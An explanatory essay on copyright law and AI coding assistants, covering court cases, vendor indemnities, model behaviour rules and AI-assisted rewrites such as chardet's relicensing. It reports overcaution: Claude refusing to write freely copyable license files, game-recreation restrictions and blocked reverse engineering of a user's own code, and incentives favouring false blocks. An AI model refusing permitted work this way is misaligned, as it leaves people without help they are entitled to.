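Copying even a short function can infringe copyright. In Oracle's lawsuit against Google over the Java programming language, a jury found that Google had infringed copyright by copying `rangeCheck`, a nine-line function from a file of more than 3,000 lines. The function checks whether two positions fall within a list. The programmer who wrote it had later reused it in sorting code for Google, which made the copying hard to deny. An appeals court upheld the finding in 2014. The parties had agreed to zero damages for `rangeCheck`, which suggests that a single copy of this size may lead to little or no damages.

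### *Google v. Oracle* and the parts of a program that others call

That lawsuit was mainly about roughly 11,500 lines of declaring code, which names Java's functions and specifies how other programs call them. Google copied these lines so that programmers who knew Java could write apps for Android, its phone operating system. Google wrote its own implementing code, which carries out the functions.

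In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the copying was fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market. The majority thought declaring code was further from the core of copyright than most code because it is closely tied to ideas that nobody can own. Google had used it to build something new, taken 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in question, and entered a market where Oracle's predecessor was not well placed to succeed. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covers declaring code, and did not decide whether it does.

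The same division applies to the 40 lines of Larksort. The first line might be `def larksort(items, reverse=False):`, which another program needs to match exactly to call the function. An assistant that reproduces that line so the payroll company can swap in a different library has a good argument from *Google v. Oracle*. The decision helps much less with the other 39 lines, because Google had written its own code for that part.

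### Whether the user or the vendor makes the copy

The Larksort author can sue the payroll company for shipping the code, but it is less clear whether the vendor also infringed.

Courts generally require "volitional conduct" for direct infringement, meaning that the defendant itself did something that caused the copying. The owner of a self-service photocopier usually does not infringe when a customer copies a book. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the music publishers want a ruling that Anthropic directly infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's output. It also reports Anthropic's reply that users supply the volitional conduct behind any lyrics Claude writes.

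The photocopier comparison fits some uses of a coding assistant better than others. Someone who repeatedly prompts a model to extract a particular file has chosen what to copy, but a developer who asks for "a fast merge sort" has not, and may never have heard of Larksort. In both cases the vendor's model supplies the text, whereas a photocopier's customer brings the book.

If users make the copies, a copyright owner can still argue that the vendor contributed to the infringement. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in March 2026 with *Cox v. Sony*. As Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) explains, the Court held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if its own conduct was conscious and culpable. GitHub had supported this standard in an industry brief, and in its *Developer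 policy update* it welcomes the ruling for giving legal certainty to platforms that host users' material.

GitHub was writing about code that people upload, and a court may not treat code that Copilot generates the same way. But *Cox* gives every AI vendor a strong reason to argue that its users do the copying. If a court agrees, the vendor avoids direct liability, and the copyright owner must prove that the vendor had culpable intent. The developer, who did not know where the code came from, would then carry most of the legal risk.

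Judge Eumi Lee had not ruled on the publishers' and Anthropic's motions when she held a hearing in late October 2026. She called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### Whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy

Blocking output does not address a claim that the model itself is a copy. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court accepted such a claim from GEMA, a society that licenses music on behalf of songwriters, and ruled against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts.

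OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The court held that the models contained reproductions of the lyrics, even if stored as probabilities, because a user could recover the words from them. European law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, but in the court's view this exception covers analysis and not the lasting storage of a work in a model. The court also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output.

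The judgment could still be appealed when the court announced it, and other German courts do not have to follow a trial court. A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It held that an image-generating model that does not store the pictures it trained on is not an "infringing copy" under British law. The evidence also differed, because GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics almost word for word.

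American law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a stable form, from which people can perceive or reproduce it "with the aid of a machine or device". Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a model meets this definition if someone can extract a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a work from it. The objection that weights are only numbers is weak, since a music file is only numbers too.

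Probability is a more serious difficulty, which is why Lemley and Cooper put "copies" in quotation marks in the title of *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. A music file plays the same song every time, while a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including books outside its training data. If a model has probability *p* of producing a passage, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get it. For the *Great Gatsby* passage that Cooper and colleagues tested, a user would rarely need more than two. If the probability were one in 1,000, a determined person could still extract the text, but an ordinary user would almost never see it. At one in a trillion, calling the model a copy would make little sense.

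A court would have to draw a line somewhere along this range, and it might also consider how much of the work the user had to type in first. The outcome could differ from work to work within the same model. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce a Harry Potter book but not *Sandman Slim*, so perhaps only the Harry Potter author would have a claim over its weights.

The question matters most to companies that publish their weights. If those weights contain Larksort, each download could be a new copy of it, and a filter on the company's website would not prevent that. The company would have to license the code, keep it out of training or find a way to remove it from the trained model. StarCoder2's developers kept copyleft files out of training.

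### Training as infringement

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* concerned only training. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service attaches to court decisions. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this training was not fair use.

The court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision may also change, because ROSS has asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports.

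ROSS was building a rival to Westlaw, and its tool answered questions by finding existing court opinions. Coding models write new text, and companies do not usually subscribe to Copilot in place of a particular open-source library. That distinction weakens as agents learn to rebuild whole projects on request. A developer who sells licenses to a library might then argue, much as Thomson Reuters did, that the model's vendor had used the work to build a substitute for it.

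### The European commitment on outputs

European regulators have addressed output more directly. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta declined.

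The commitment also covers models that a company supplies to other businesses, so Anthropic has a reason to apply its filter to Claude inside products such as Cursor.

The Code sets no similarity threshold or maximum number of mistakes, so it would be hard to say whether a given filter is good enough. It also does not require vendors to prevent all copying. An assistant that writes the GPL into a LICENSE file does not produce anything "in an infringing manner", so Anthropic's filter goes beyond the Code's requirements when it blocks that file. A filter that often did so might not count as proportionate.

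### Pressure to filter, and the limits of lawsuits as evidence

Court records contain some direct evidence that litigation encourages filtering. In the music publishers' case, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models, and Judge Lee approved the agreement in January 2025. Anthropic had described its content filter by July 2024, so the agreement did not create the filter, but it may have made the company more reluctant to loosen it. The agreement is about lyrics, but it could also be affecting programmers if the same system checks code.

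Filtering has also helped Anthropic in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users, and that the authors did not allege that any infringing output had reached the public. He wrote that the case would have been different if any had.

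Legal pressure mostly encourages vendors to block more output. A copyright owner can sue over a copy that a filter misses and might recover thousands of dollars for a single work. A developer who gets an error message instead of a license file has no comparable claim. A vendor concerned only with lawsuits would therefore accept many false blocks to prevent one infringing output, although the risk of losing customers to another assistant can lead it to block less.

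Lawsuits are much less useful for measuring how often assistants copy code. Plaintiffs choose their best examples, and even those can be as weak as `isPrime`. Defendants' successes are no better as evidence. In a second suit by the music publishers, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the claim about Claude's outputs because the complaint gave no example of an output that reproduced any of the 20,517 works at issue (PayAuthors, *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting*, 2026). In November 2026 the judge dismissed claims over those songs but let the publishers amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The lack of examples might mean that Claude does not reproduce the lyrics, that its filter stops them, or that nobody has searched thoroughly.

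Better figures could come from discovery, when each side must hand over documents. A vendor's logs might show how many outputs its filter stopped and what they matched. Even then, the figures may not be clear or public. The first lyrics case began in 2023 and is well past discovery, yet Law360 reports that Judge Lee's "overarching concern" at the October hearing was that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

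## What vendors' behavior rules and contracts say

AI companies publish behavior rules, which describe how a model should respond to requests, and contracts, which specify who pays if its output infringes copyright. Together, these documents show when the companies want caution and when they don't.

### Rules for the models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The February 2025 version told models to respect creators and their intellectual property rights while still trying to help the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists this rule among the platform rules, which neither an app's developer nor its user can override. OpenAI's example was song lyrics, which a model should not reproduce in full unless they are in the public domain.

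Under another rule in the same version, models were to comply when a user asked them to translate, summarize, or otherwise transform or analyze material the user had supplied. They were generally to assume that the user had the right to supply it.

OpenAI reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Creators' rights are not listed among them, but would fit most naturally under harm minimization. OpenAI said in the announcement that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Requests for code are often such cases, because the answer depends on a license and on what the user plans to do.

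Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, says Claude should care about creators' rights and not help infringe them. It also says that people have many legitimate reasons to use existing works, including analysis, brief quotation and parody. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Copyright infringement is not one of them, so Claude has to weigh creators' rights against the benefits of helping.

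Neither company's rule on creators mentions source code or open-source licenses. The examples involve songs and other creative works, where copying a whole work usually requires the owner's permission. Open-source licenses already grant that permission, subject to conditions.

### Applying the rules to three requests

A request to write out the GPL is the easiest case. Anyone may copy the license word for word, so an exact copy respects its owner's rights better than a paraphrase would. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the Spec's "Stay in bounds" section as covering all the intended reasons to refuse, and none seems to apply here. A model may also copy the Spec in full, since OpenAI released it under a public-domain dedication. A bilingual copy on CSDN reproduces that dedication.

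A model could still overgeneralize from these rules. It might learn from the lyrics example to avoid any long exact passage, or from a reference to brief quotation that longer quotation is always wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar reason for withholding licenses in the Reddit test. The constitution's guidance on creators does not support that refusal if the creator has already given permission.

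A close translation of a GPL library into another programming language, such as Rust, is normally a derivative work, which the GPL allows people to make and distribute under the same license. If a developer pastes in Larksort's code and asks for a Rust version, OpenAI's transformation rule favors writing it. Claude should probably write it too, unless the developer has said that the port will go into the closed payroll program. In that case, it could offer to write a new sorting routine. If the developer has not mentioned plans for the port, the most useful answer would probably include the port, the original copyright notice and a sentence about the GPL's conditions.

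The third request is for an app that behaves like a named product, such as a to-do list that works like Todoist. Copyright does not cover what a program does, so both companies' rules allow the model to give substantial help. The model should avoid copying the product's artwork and text. Using the product's name or logo could also raise trademark problems.

However, Anthropic's October 2026 rule against recreating existing games was much stricter, and a developer who had read only the constitution would not have expected it. The rule was also more specific than the constitution, so it probably influenced Claude's behavior more. A company's published principles are therefore better evidence of what it intends than of what its product will do at a given time.

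### How an indemnity shifts risk

If the Larksort author sues the payroll company, the company normally pays its own lawyers and any damages. An indemnity shifts those costs to the vendor. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, and to pay any resulting judgments or settlements. The promise applied only if the customer had used the product's built-in guardrails and content filters.

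An indemnity does not supply the missing license, so the payroll company might still have to replace the 40 lines. The author would be no better off, except that a large vendor may be able to pay more than a small company.

Conditions like Microsoft's can make blocking attractive even when the filter makes many mistakes. Suppose a company has 200 developers and the filter takes up one minute of each developer's time a week. Over 50 weeks, that is about 167 hours, or $16,700 at $100 an hour. If an uninsured claim would cost $1 million, the coverage alone would justify the filter whenever the yearly chance of a claim was above about 1.7%. The real chance may be much lower, but the company's lawyers have no good figures for it. They also have a reason to prefer blocking, because they would have to explain an uninsured loss and nobody is likely to ask them about a blocked suggestion.

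Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out more detailed conditions for companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. For a product that generates code, the customer must:

- add a standing instruction that directs the model to prevent copyright infringement
- test whether the product reproduces other people's material, fix any significant continuing problem and keep a report
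- turn on a detector for protected code, which can either block matches or annotate them
- block attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules

Customers who choose annotation must comply with any license cited for the disputed code. Annotation isn't an option for text generation, where the detector for protected text must block matches. The difference makes sense because a customer can often comply with an open-source license but can do little with a notice that a paragraph comes from a novel. A product that generates both code and general text must meet both sets of conditions, so it could block the text of the GPL even when it only annotates code under that license.

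The required instruction encourages model refusals as well as filter blocks. Customers who ask Microsoft to defend them must also prove that they met the conditions. They need evidence that they looked for copied material, but Microsoft does not ask them to measure how often the product refuses lawful requests. A customer who wants to stay covered therefore has little reason to make the instruction less cautious.

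### How Copilot's conditions changed

GitHub's first indemnity for business users of Copilot was fairly weak. It covered at most the greater of $500,000 and what the customer had paid for Copilot over the previous 12 months. It excluded claims over code that differed from Copilot's suggestion and did not protect customers who had failed to follow reasonable review practices or to use all the filters.

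GitHub removed most of these limits during 2023, according to its log of contract changes, *Updates to Customer Terms*. In March it deleted the dollar cap and the condition about review practices, and applied the better terms to existing customers too. In June it replaced the requirement to use "all filtering features" with a requirement to set the matching filter to Block. In September it deleted the clause that excluded altered code.

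Later descriptions of Copilot's coverage often still limit it to unmodified code, although GitHub appears from the log to have removed that limit from its Copilot terms by late 2023. Salva's *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot* describes the coverage this way, and State of AI's *Enterprise IP Concerns with AI-Generated Code* quotes attorney Kate Downing's argument that the exceptions "threaten to swallow the indemnity whole". Her objection would be serious if changing a variable name ended the coverage, since developers edit much of what an assistant writes. A customer's general agreement could still exclude modified code. The later Copilot terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot*, extend whatever defense that agreement provides to "the Suggestions you receive".

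In September 2024 GitHub also deleted the Block requirement from its own terms and moved the filter conditions to Microsoft's list of required mitigations. Under that list, customers must either set the filter to Block or allow matches with references and comply with the cited licenses. Microsoft dates this condition to November 2023, but GitHub's terms for direct customers mentioned only the Block setting until September 2024.

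Under the second option, a company can keep its coverage and still let developers see matching code. Many administrators may not know this. According to Microsoft's training page *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, they must block matching code for GitHub to take responsibility. A copy of the page from late April 2026 still described the filter as "required for IP indemnity". An administrator who followed this advice would block code that developers could have used lawfully by adding a notice.

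### The reported change of April 3, 2026

Le Fil IA's *Agents de codage IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that since April 3, 2026, Microsoft has offered unlimited indemnity for unmodified code from Copilot Business and Enterprise without requiring the matching filter. The individual plans, from Free to Max, remain excluded. The article is a machine-written summary of a comparison that the technology site MarkTechPost published on September 26, and no person read the summary before publication.

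Neither company's change log confirms this. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* has entries for April 1 and April 13 but not April 3, and neither has anything about Copilot's filter. GitHub's log has no April entry, but it lists a new document, the Generative AI Services Terms, which took effect on March 5 for new subscriptions and renewals. GitHub says the new terms include the commitments in the old ones.

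Evidence from later in the year also counts against the report. Licensing consultancy SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a commentary on the June terms, dates the last change to Microsoft's list of mitigations to March 20. The list then named GitHub Copilot as one of two services with configurable safety systems. In its August edition, SAMexpert found that the list still had separate requirements for Copilot, which customers had to meet to be covered by Microsoft even if they never changed the default settings.

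A 2024 copy of Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings* contained a clause on defending customers against third-party claims. By March 2026, the page's Copilot section had neither that clause nor a filter condition. On June 1, Microsoft removed the whole section because GitHub now had its own terms for generative AI. Someone who compared only these pages might have concluded that the condition was gone, but the general terms for Microsoft's online services still referred customers to the list.

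The report could still be right. As SAMexpert points out, Microsoft can change the list without changing the contract that refers to it, so the change logs may miss an important revision. The requirements that remained in August might have concerned something other than the filter, and GitHub's new terms might have differed from Microsoft's on this point.

Which terms apply to a customer also depends on when and where it bought Copilot. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, the new document applies to generative AI services licensed directly from GitHub, while the archived Copilot terms apply to direct purchases before March 5. Under the archived terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms*, use of Copilot is "subject to" the required mitigations. A company that has not renewed since March may therefore still have the older conditions.

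On the available evidence, a company should not assume that it is still covered if it turns the filter off. It could keep the filter on Block, comply with the licenses that Copilot cites, or ask GitHub to confirm the change in writing. Terms.Law, in an automated reading of the terms, similarly recommends that organizations treat the filter as required if they want the protection.

### What other vendors cover

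The details for Kiro, Cursor and Cognition below come from Le Fil IA. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, and it bought the editor Windsurf and renamed it Devin Desktop in June 2026. The rows for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic summarize their standard business terms as of 2025, which the companies may have revised since. Negotiated contracts can differ from any of these terms.

| Vendor | Are outputs covered? | Plans | Main conditions and limits |
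|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Kiro | Yes, for copyright claims, with no cap | Pro, Pro+, Pro Max and Power | The customer must leave safety filters on and not supply infringing input |
| Cursor | Yes, with no cap based on fees | Customers under its master agreement | The agreement, updated on August 13, 2026, expressly covers "Suggestions" |
| Cognition | No | None | Outputs count as customer data, which Cognition does not indemnify |
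| Google | Yes | Gemini Code Assist Standard and Enterprise | No coverage if the customer ignores or disables citations or filters, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe |
| OpenAI | Yes | API and ChatGPT Enterprise | Similar to Google's, and also excludes output that the customer modified or combined with other products |
| Anthropic | Yes | Commercial plans, including the API | Excludes claims arising from the customer's changes to the output or from combining it with other material |

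The exclusions for modified and combined output look especially broad when applied to code, because almost everything an assistant writes becomes part of a larger program. A sorting function, for example, is useful to a payroll company only as part of its payroll program. A vendor would probably have difficulty refusing to defend a customer against a claim about 40 lines that the model copied and the customer left unchanged. If a developer had rewritten half of those lines, the vendor and customer could easily disagree about whether the original output or the rewrite had caused the claim.

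Under Google's conditions, coverage can depend on how a customer handles citations as well as on blocking. A company that receives a citation to a GPL project but ships the code without meeting the license has ignored a tool that Google provided, and may lose its coverage. Using the citation to comply would have put it in a better legal position.

Kiro's condition is harder to interpret, because Amazon might regard turning on code references as disabling a safety filter. A company that wants its developers to see references should ask Amazon before changing the setting for everyone.

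Cognition leaves the risk of infringing output with the customer. It also limits its general liability to twice the annual fees on its Enterprise plan, and to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, on its Pro, Max and Teams plans. These caps would cover little of a large claim, even if the customer found another basis for holding Cognition responsible. An Enterprise customer might be able to negotiate better terms in its order form, which can override the standard agreement.

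Cursor's indemnity terms appear to have become more generous during 2026. State of AI's *Corporate AI Coding Tools* (2026), an unsigned comparison from March, lists Cursor as offering no indemnity. Le Fil IA describes the August update as broadening existing coverage, so the March comparison may have been wrong or may have referred only to output.

The contract that applies may not be with the company that made the model. Anthropic says a business using Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud does so under its existing commercial agreement. A Cursor customer using Claude would normally seek protection from Cursor. Developers on Anthropic's individual plans are covered by separate consumer terms, which do not include the commercial indemnity. Two people could therefore receive the same code from the same model, but only one would have a vendor that would pay for a legal defense.

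Under GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025), larger customers have been covered since July 2025 when they use preview software and its output, with no liability cap. In August 2025, however, GitHub added wording that restricted previews to internal evaluation, so a company that ships code from a preview tool may have gone beyond the permitted use.

### What a dropped condition would reveal

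If Microsoft did drop the filter condition, it may have done so because it considers infringement claims unlikely or cheap. GitHub's figures give that view some support, since matches with public code are uncommon and many are trivial. By April 2026, Microsoft had also had more than two years to see how many customers asked for help under its promise, a number it presumably knows but has not published.

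Changes in the law are a weaker explanation. *Cox v. Sony*, which GitHub welcomed nine days before the reported change, protects service providers, while an indemnity makes the vendor pay for claims against its users. If copyright owners respond by suing customers instead of vendors, the indemnity could cost vendors more. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub* came five months too late to have influenced the reported change.

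Competition may explain the change better. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* describes a market that has grown rapidly and become more complex since mid-2025. Kiro and Cursor now offer uncapped coverage, and purchasing departments may prefer the contract with the fewest conditions. A vendor might accept a higher risk of claims to win a customer with thousands of developers. Excluding individual plans fits this explanation, although vendors rarely indemnify individuals anyway.

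Making indemnity conditional on a filter also makes less sense as developers move from autocomplete to agents. According to a Microsoft blog post on Copilot's indemnity, the filter does not apply to one of the Copilot products. It does not apply to several Copilot agents either. Under the 2023 wording, a customer met the condition by choosing the right setting, even if the product did not apply it. Microsoft may have decided that the condition no longer reduced its risk enough to justify the trouble.

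If the first explanation is right and Microsoft had measured the risk and found it low, that would be indirect evidence that Copilot rarely produces code that leads to a claim. If Microsoft was instead competing for customers, Copilot could be producing such code as often as before, with Microsoft paying for more of the consequences. Even very few claims would not show that copying was rare, because copying in closed programs usually goes unnoticed.

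Contracts are even less informative about false blocks. Cursor can promise to defend its customers' use of Claude's suggestions, but it cannot turn off Anthropic's filter. The model may also refuse to produce matching code even when a customer's contract allows it.

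## AI rewrites of licensed software and open-source projects' responses

The developers whose license files Claude would not write wanted it to be less cautious about copyright. Other open-source developers want AI assistants to be more cautious, because an assistant can now rewrite a whole program, and the person who asked for the rewrite can release it under a different license.

### The chardet dispute

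Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a weaker copyleft license that lets closed-source programs use a library but keeps the library itself under the LGPL. Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that Pilgrim withdrew from public internet life in 2011 and that Dan Blanchard has made every release since July 2012.

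Blanchard had wanted a different license for years, because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. But as tuananh (2026) points out in *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*, relicensing usually requires the consent of every code contributor. Pilgrim's code was also a port of Mozilla's encoding detector, so even his consent might not have been enough. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) quotes Blanchard as writing in 2021, "Believe me, if we could, I would."

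On March 2, 2026, Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Claude Code, under the MIT license. It kept the old name and public functions, so most programs could switch without changes. The chardet *Changelog* (2026) reports that the rewrite runs up to 41 times faster than version 6 and is 2.3 percentage points more accurate on the project's test files. These gains count against the claim by a commenter on Corbet's article that Blanchard's only motive was to escape the license.

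Two days later, Pilgrim objected on the project's issue tracker. He argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". In his view, adding a code generator gave them no extra rights.

Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code well and that this was not a traditional clean-room rewrite. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code does not derive from the old, and that he could show this independence by measuring the code itself. He used JPlag, the plagiarism detector used in several of the experiments on code models. Version 7.0.0 was at most 1.29% similar to the previous release and 0.64% similar to version 1.1, while other releases typically scored 80% to 93%. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* gives the average similarity to the old code as 0.04%.

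He said he wrote a design document, started in an empty repository without the old source, and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He then reviewed and tested what it wrote. The instruction to Claude is weak evidence that it avoided such code, since a similar instruction had no significant effect on GPT-4 Turbo in the experiment by Colombo and colleagues. The separation from the old source was also incomplete. Willison found in the published plan that Claude had looked at one existing file, `metadata/charsets.py`, which lists encodings and their properties. Copyright does not cover facts, which make up most of such a list, but it might protect the way the author arranged them.

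Claude complied with the request, and neither Willison nor Corbet mentions a warning. A matching filter would probably have blocked little, because the code differed so much from the original.

### What happened to version 7

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, agreed with Blanchard on the main question. In a Fedora mailing-list thread that Beasley (2026) started, Fontana wrote that he was not persuaded that version 7.0.0 was a copy or derivative work of the LGPL versions. However, he questioned the MIT license because Blanchard might have no copyright to license in code that Claude wrote.

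On March 24, Blanchard replaced the MIT license with 0BSD, which, unlike MIT, does not require users to keep a notice. He applied it to every 7.x release, and chardet now lists 7.0.0 as "0BSD-licensed".

Some projects that distribute chardet have avoided version 7. Beasley said in March that he could keep version 6 in Fedora, a major Linux distribution, "for quite a while". The Yocto Project, which helps companies build Linux systems for their devices, restricted itself to version 6 in May. In July, *python3-chardet* (Anavi, 2026) proposed an upgrade to version 7.4.3, which Yocto rejected. A reviewer cited the license controversy and an earlier note that Debian and Fedora were "steering clear of 7.x". Yocto's reviewers had a working older version and saw no reason to take the risk, though they did not conclude that the new license was invalid.

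Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy is leading an analysis of the case that the organization plans to publish. He warned that the work would take a long time and advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime. Corbet expected the license change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers himself, which would be expensive and might not succeed.

### Clean-room claims when the model may know the original

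In a clean-room rewrite, the people who write the new program have never seen the old one. Compaq used this method in 1982 to clone the BIOS, the startup software of IBM's personal computer. One team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification, which a second team used to write a new program. If some lines still matched, Compaq could show that the second team had no IBM code to copy from.

*The Chardet Controversy*, a commentary by the licensing lawyer Meeker, suggests that an AI can serve as a neutral party between a developer who knows the old code and the new implementation. This may address Blanchard's knowledge of chardet, but Claude's training data very likely included earlier versions of the library too, though outsiders cannot confirm it. A model trained on the original is less like a neutral party than like a second team that has already read IBM's code.

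Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, includes a detailed example of what Claude could reproduce. It concerns the two bytes that stand for the Chinese character 你 in GB2312, an older Chinese encoding. The old chardet tests such bytes with a separate "state machine" for each possible encoding:

1. One table sorts each byte into a class, such as "can start a two-byte character".
2. A second table uses that class to decide what the machine should expect next.
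3. In UTF-8, the first byte could start a character, but the second cannot continue it, so that machine reports an error.
4. The GB2312 machine accepts the pair.

The page presents this as Claude reproducing the old design and its byte classifications, which goes well beyond knowing that chardet exists. This is good evidence that Claude had learned from the original or from descriptions of it, but weaker evidence of infringement, because a state machine is a method and the encodings determine most of the classifications. Version 7 also replaced the old detectors with a 12-stage process.

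An empty repository does not prevent a model from recalling code. In tests by Ding and colleagues, some Claude models that started from an empty folder wrote programs that were almost entirely existing text. Blanchard's JPlag scores are therefore more useful than his account of the setup, because they could have revealed such copying.

Blanchard's reply that only the result matters has a sound legal basis, because access to the old code alone does not prove infringement. Fontana noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable material from the old versions in the new one. Meeker thinks this is probably the right copyright analysis.

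Low similarity does not always settle the question, however. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would score low although most people would call it derivative. It is also easy to ask a model for a different style, and someone could have an agent keep rewriting a program until its JPlag score fell while preserving its detailed structure. To rule that out for chardet, an expert would have to compare how the two versions organize their work. The published design documents make this easier than it would be for most rewrites.

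Blanchard's decision to keep the chardet name added to the dispute. ShiftMag argues that he should have released the rewrite as a separate project, since he presented independent code as the next version of the old library. Meeker treats this mainly as a trademark question and suggests that Blanchard may control the name after maintaining chardet for so long. A new name would have caused less confusion but would not have changed whether the code was derivative.

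### Asahi Linux's move to the GPL

Asahi Linux develops the software needed to run Linux on Apple's recent Macs, and much of this work involves figuring out undocumented hardware. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) credits one developer with nearly five years of intermittent work on Thunderbolt, a high-speed connection. Someone who copies the finished driver avoids most of that effort.

Asahi Linux usually chose the MIT license so that others, including the BSD operating systems, could reuse its code. In November 2026 it announced that it was moving all its repositories to the GPL, version 2 or later. It said people had tried to "hijack our work" to replace the project and make money from Linux on Apple hardware. According to the statement quoted in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), some had published unfinished code from developers' personal copies without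 credit, or had "lazily rewritten" it with a language model to hide its origin.

The statement did not name the people or the model, so it is unclear whether an assistant warned them first. If the account is accurate, at least one model must have complied. A matching filter would be poorly suited here because its index might not yet include unfinished code, and a thorough rewrite would leave little text to match.

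Asahi said that the MIT license "explicitly allows this", which is only partly true. The license allows commercial reuse, but Prakash (2026) notes in *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* that removing the attribution already violates it. The GPL's source-code requirement makes it harder to sell a closed product and easier to spot copying. It would not help against a rewrite that contained none of Asahi's protected expression, because that rewrite would need no license from Asahi.

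The GPL also does not apply to copies that people already received under the MIT license. Asahi did not explain how it would relicense existing contributions or say whether all past contributors had agreed. Their agreement may not be necessary, since the MIT license lets recipients "sublicense" the software. Readers of Corbet's article argued at length about what that word permits, although developers have long combined MIT and GPL code.

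Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) compares Asahi's license change to one by Wine, which lets Linux users run Windows programs. Wine moved to the LGPL in 2002 over concerns about closed versions of its code. Asahi's change makes things harder for projects that did nothing wrong. Slashdot reports criticism from BSD developers, and OpenBSD relies on Asahi's m1n1 bootloader to run on Apple's chips.

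### Clones of Adobe's applications

Developers can also use an assistant to imitate commercial software without seeing its source. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) describes how Brandon Thomas, chief executive of ArtCraft, used Claude Opus 5.5 to make replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop and Premiere. Thomas released them as open source and called them "clean-room replacements", but said they were very early versions. His company now offers similar programs for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and computer-aided design.

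Thomas has a stronger argument than Blanchard that the model did not copy source code, because Adobe does not publish Photoshop's source. The greater risk is that the replacements reproduce Adobe's icons, artwork or help text. Walled Culture also describes REA, a tool that lets agents inspect finished programs and rebuild their features. An agent that examines a compiled program may learn a lot about how its author wrote it, so using REA is further from a clean room than working from a description of what the program does.

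Copyright never stopped anyone from writing a program with the same functions as an existing one. The cost of writing it also protected companies, and AI has reduced that cost. Walled Culture overstates the change when it concludes that AI rewrites make copyright in commercial software effectively irrelevant.

Claude Code's restrictions on recreating games followed within weeks of Thomas's announcement. Some users also had trouble with reverse engineering. One of them, Jarred Walton, was checking software he was developing himself, and could continue after switching to the older Opus 4.8. Walled Culture expects AI companies to add more restrictions and users to respond by moving to models they can run themselves. If so, refusals would inconvenience people like Walton while doing less to stop people determined to clone software.

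### Whether anyone can license generated code

An open-source license depends on copyright, so it may have no force over code that a model wrote. The FSFE explains that American and European law generally require a human author for copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office took this position in 1965 and reaffirmed it in January 2025. The test is whether the computer merely assisted a person or itself conceived and carried out the creative elements.

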